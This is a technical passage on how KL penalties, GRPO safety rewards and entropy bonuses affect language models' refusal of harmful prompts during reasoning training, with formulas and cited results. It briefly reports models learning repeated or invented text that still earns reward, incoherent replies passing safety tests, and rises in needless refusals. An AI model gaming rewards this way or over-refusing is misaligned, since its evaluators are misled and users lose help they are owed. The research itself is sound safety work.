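In reasoning RL, the usual KL penalty covers only maths or code prompts, where it can slow the collapse but may not stop it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used a model's own certainty as the reward for code and found that a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

An engineer could instead compute the penalty on harmful prompts. Suppose training on maths lowers the refusal rate on a harmful prompt from 90% to 60%. The divergence on that prompt is then at least 0.31 nats, which would increase a penalty computed there but not one computed only on maths prompts.

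How strongly this would protect refusal depends on β. Suppose that maths prompts push the toy model's shared parameter, which trades refusing for answering on every prompt, towards answering with a gradient of 0.0006, and that one harmful prompt has the same weight as one maths prompt. A penalty with β at 0.04 would stop the drift when refusal had fallen from 90% to about 89%. With β at 0.0001, the value Cho and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter models, refusal could fall to about 47% before the penalty balanced the maths gradient, although training would probably end long before then.

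The penalty needs only a list of harmful prompts and a frozen copy of the model, without a judge or examples of good refusals. Its weakness is that it preserves whatever the starting model did. If that model complied with 30% of the requests, the penalty would keep the trained model's compliance rate near 30%.

The penalty would also do little to counteract a reward that acts on harmful prompts. Shen and colleagues varied β, the penalty's weight, while rewarding low entropy on safety prompts. With β at 0.0001, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Raising β to 0.005 gave the best general abilities, and the model still withstood 98.3% of attacks. Maths training has no reward on harmful prompts, so a weak penalty there has much less to counteract.

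### Rewarding refusal alongside maths

A more direct approach is to mix harmful prompts into the training data and reward safe replies to them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a suitable reward, which it used in GRPO safety training with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. On a harmful prompt, the reward was one minus the average of two harm scores, so a refusal should score close to 1. The harmless prompts were meant to discourage the model from refusing everything.

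With GRPO, such a reward acts most strongly when the model starts to slip. A prompt produces a learning signal only if its group of responses includes both safe and unsafe ones. With G independent responses and a probability p of a safe one, the chance of a mixed group is

P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is about 8% when the model is safe 99% of the time and 57% when it is safe 90% of the time. If maths training began to erode refusal, the corrective signal would grow. But the formula is symmetrical, so the signal falls back to 8% when the model is safe only 1% of the time. Adding these prompts before refusal has eroded should therefore work much better than adding them afterwards.

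Khattar and colleagues usually saw lower unsafe rates after adding jailbreak prompts to maths. This somewhat supports mixing the two, even though their reward was only a majority vote.

### When every response is unsafe

The formula for mixed groups comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), which argues that an entropy bonus can make safety worse. If all eight responses to a harmful prompt are unsafe and get the same reward, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still affect training on that prompt, and neither depends on whether a response is safe.

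Their theorem gives the distribution that maximises those two terms. With weights λ_KL on the penalty and λ_H on the bonus, it is

π\*(y|q) ∝ π_ref(y|q)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here q is the prompt, y is a response and π_ref is the reference model. When both weights are positive, α is below 1, so likely responses lose probability and unlikely ones gain it, which is the reverse of sharpening. With equal weights, α is 0.5, and the optimum takes the square root of every probability before rescaling. With no KL penalty, α is 0 and all reachable responses become equally likely.

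The proof is sound, but it assumes that every response within reach is unsafe. All the probabilities in it are shares of the unsafe total, so it shows that unsafe responses become more varied and cannot show that they become more common. If the model can still refuse, the effect on refusal depends on how common refusal is and how its wording varies. Suppose refusals consist of 3 equally likely strings and harmful answers of 70, and α is 0.5:

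| Refusal share before | Share after, one string per mode | Share after, 3 refusals and 70 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Flattening the model's distribution over replies makes refusal slightly more likely when the model almost never refuses, but it can make refusal much less likely when the model usually refuses, because harmful answers can be worded in many more ways than refusals. This is a reason to avoid a strong entropy bonus on harmful prompts that the model already refuses. Maths-only training doesn't include such prompts, so the bonus could flatten replies to them only through shared parameters.

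### The evidence for unsafe diversification

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on harmful prompts with a reward for safe responses. In their preliminary experiments, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. On the hardest prompts, the unsafe rate stayed high and the unsafe responses grew more varied in meaning during training.

This matches the theorem, but it doesn't show that the entropy bonus was responsible, because no run changed the bonus's weight. Another plausible explanation is that, in groups containing a safe response, GRPO would penalise the most common unsafe ones, which could also spread probability over others. The bonus was also unusually strong. Both weights were 1.0, whereas a bonus weight of 0.002 was enough to make entropy climb in the maths runs by Jin and colleagues.

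Ordinary GRPO with a safety reward still made three of the four main models safer. The next table gives the average error across four benchmarks, three for harmful responses and one for needless refusals. Beacon is the remedy that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Before | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
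| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

Some large changes don't show up in the averages. Qwen3-4B gave fewer harmful responses on two benchmarks after GRPO, but its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became much safer, but it also refused 25.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 0.4%.

Beacon adds a written safe response to each harmful prompt and trains the model to make that response more likely, so the update has a direction even when every sampled response is unsafe. It keeps only the three-quarters of sampled responses with the greatest contrast in advantage. It also scores responses to harmless prompts partly on usefulness, and applies an extra KL penalty only to those prompts.

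Tests on Qwen3-8B that removed one part of this design at a time give it mixed support. Removing the written responses raised the average error from 1.9% to 4.7%. But the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training was about 50% with or without them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the written responses rescued the training signal.

Beacon's results are more encouraging about entropy bonuses than the theorem is. Its reported settings keep the bonus at 1.0, yet unsafe responses became rarer and less varied than under ordinary GRPO. An entropy bonus therefore seems compatible with safety, as long as another part of the objective favours safe replies.

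The KL penalty on harmless prompts is also relevant to maths training. Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of the harmless test prompts with the penalty and 6.6% without it. The penalty protected the model's behaviour on harmless prompts while a reward changed its behaviour on harmful ones. In maths training, a penalty on harmful prompts would similarly protect refusals while the reward changed how the model answers maths problems. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless prompts had a reward of their own.

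### When entropy rises too far

Entropy can also rise without anyone trying to raise it. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models as agents to complete household tasks in a text game, shop on a simulated website, or answer questions with a search engine. Entropy fell at first, as it does in maths training, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again.

Li and colleagues attribute the rises in entropy to interference between responses. Once a model has learned the required format, its successful and failed attempts look very similar in its internal representations, so penalising a failure also lowers the probability of successes. As the most likely attempts lose probability, the distribution flattens and the attempts become more varied. This variety reduces the interference, and training concentrates on successful attempts again until they become too similar.

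In samples of 1,024 attempts per checkpoint, repeated sentences and selections of product features that weren't on the web page became more common as entropy rose. Some of these behaviors persisted after entropy fell, because an attempt with repeated sentences could still succeed and earn a reward. In one run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model stopped earning any reward on the shopping task. Adding a loss that trained the model to represent successes and failures differently made entropy steadier, and the same model then succeeded 79.7% of the time.

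These runs show that high entropy can mean worse text rather than a wider choice of good responses. A safety test could easily miss the difference, because incoherent replies to harmful requests usually count as safe. The runs don't show that entropy-preserving methods are unsafe, because they didn't use Clip-Higher or an entropy bonus to raise entropy, and they didn't measure refusal.
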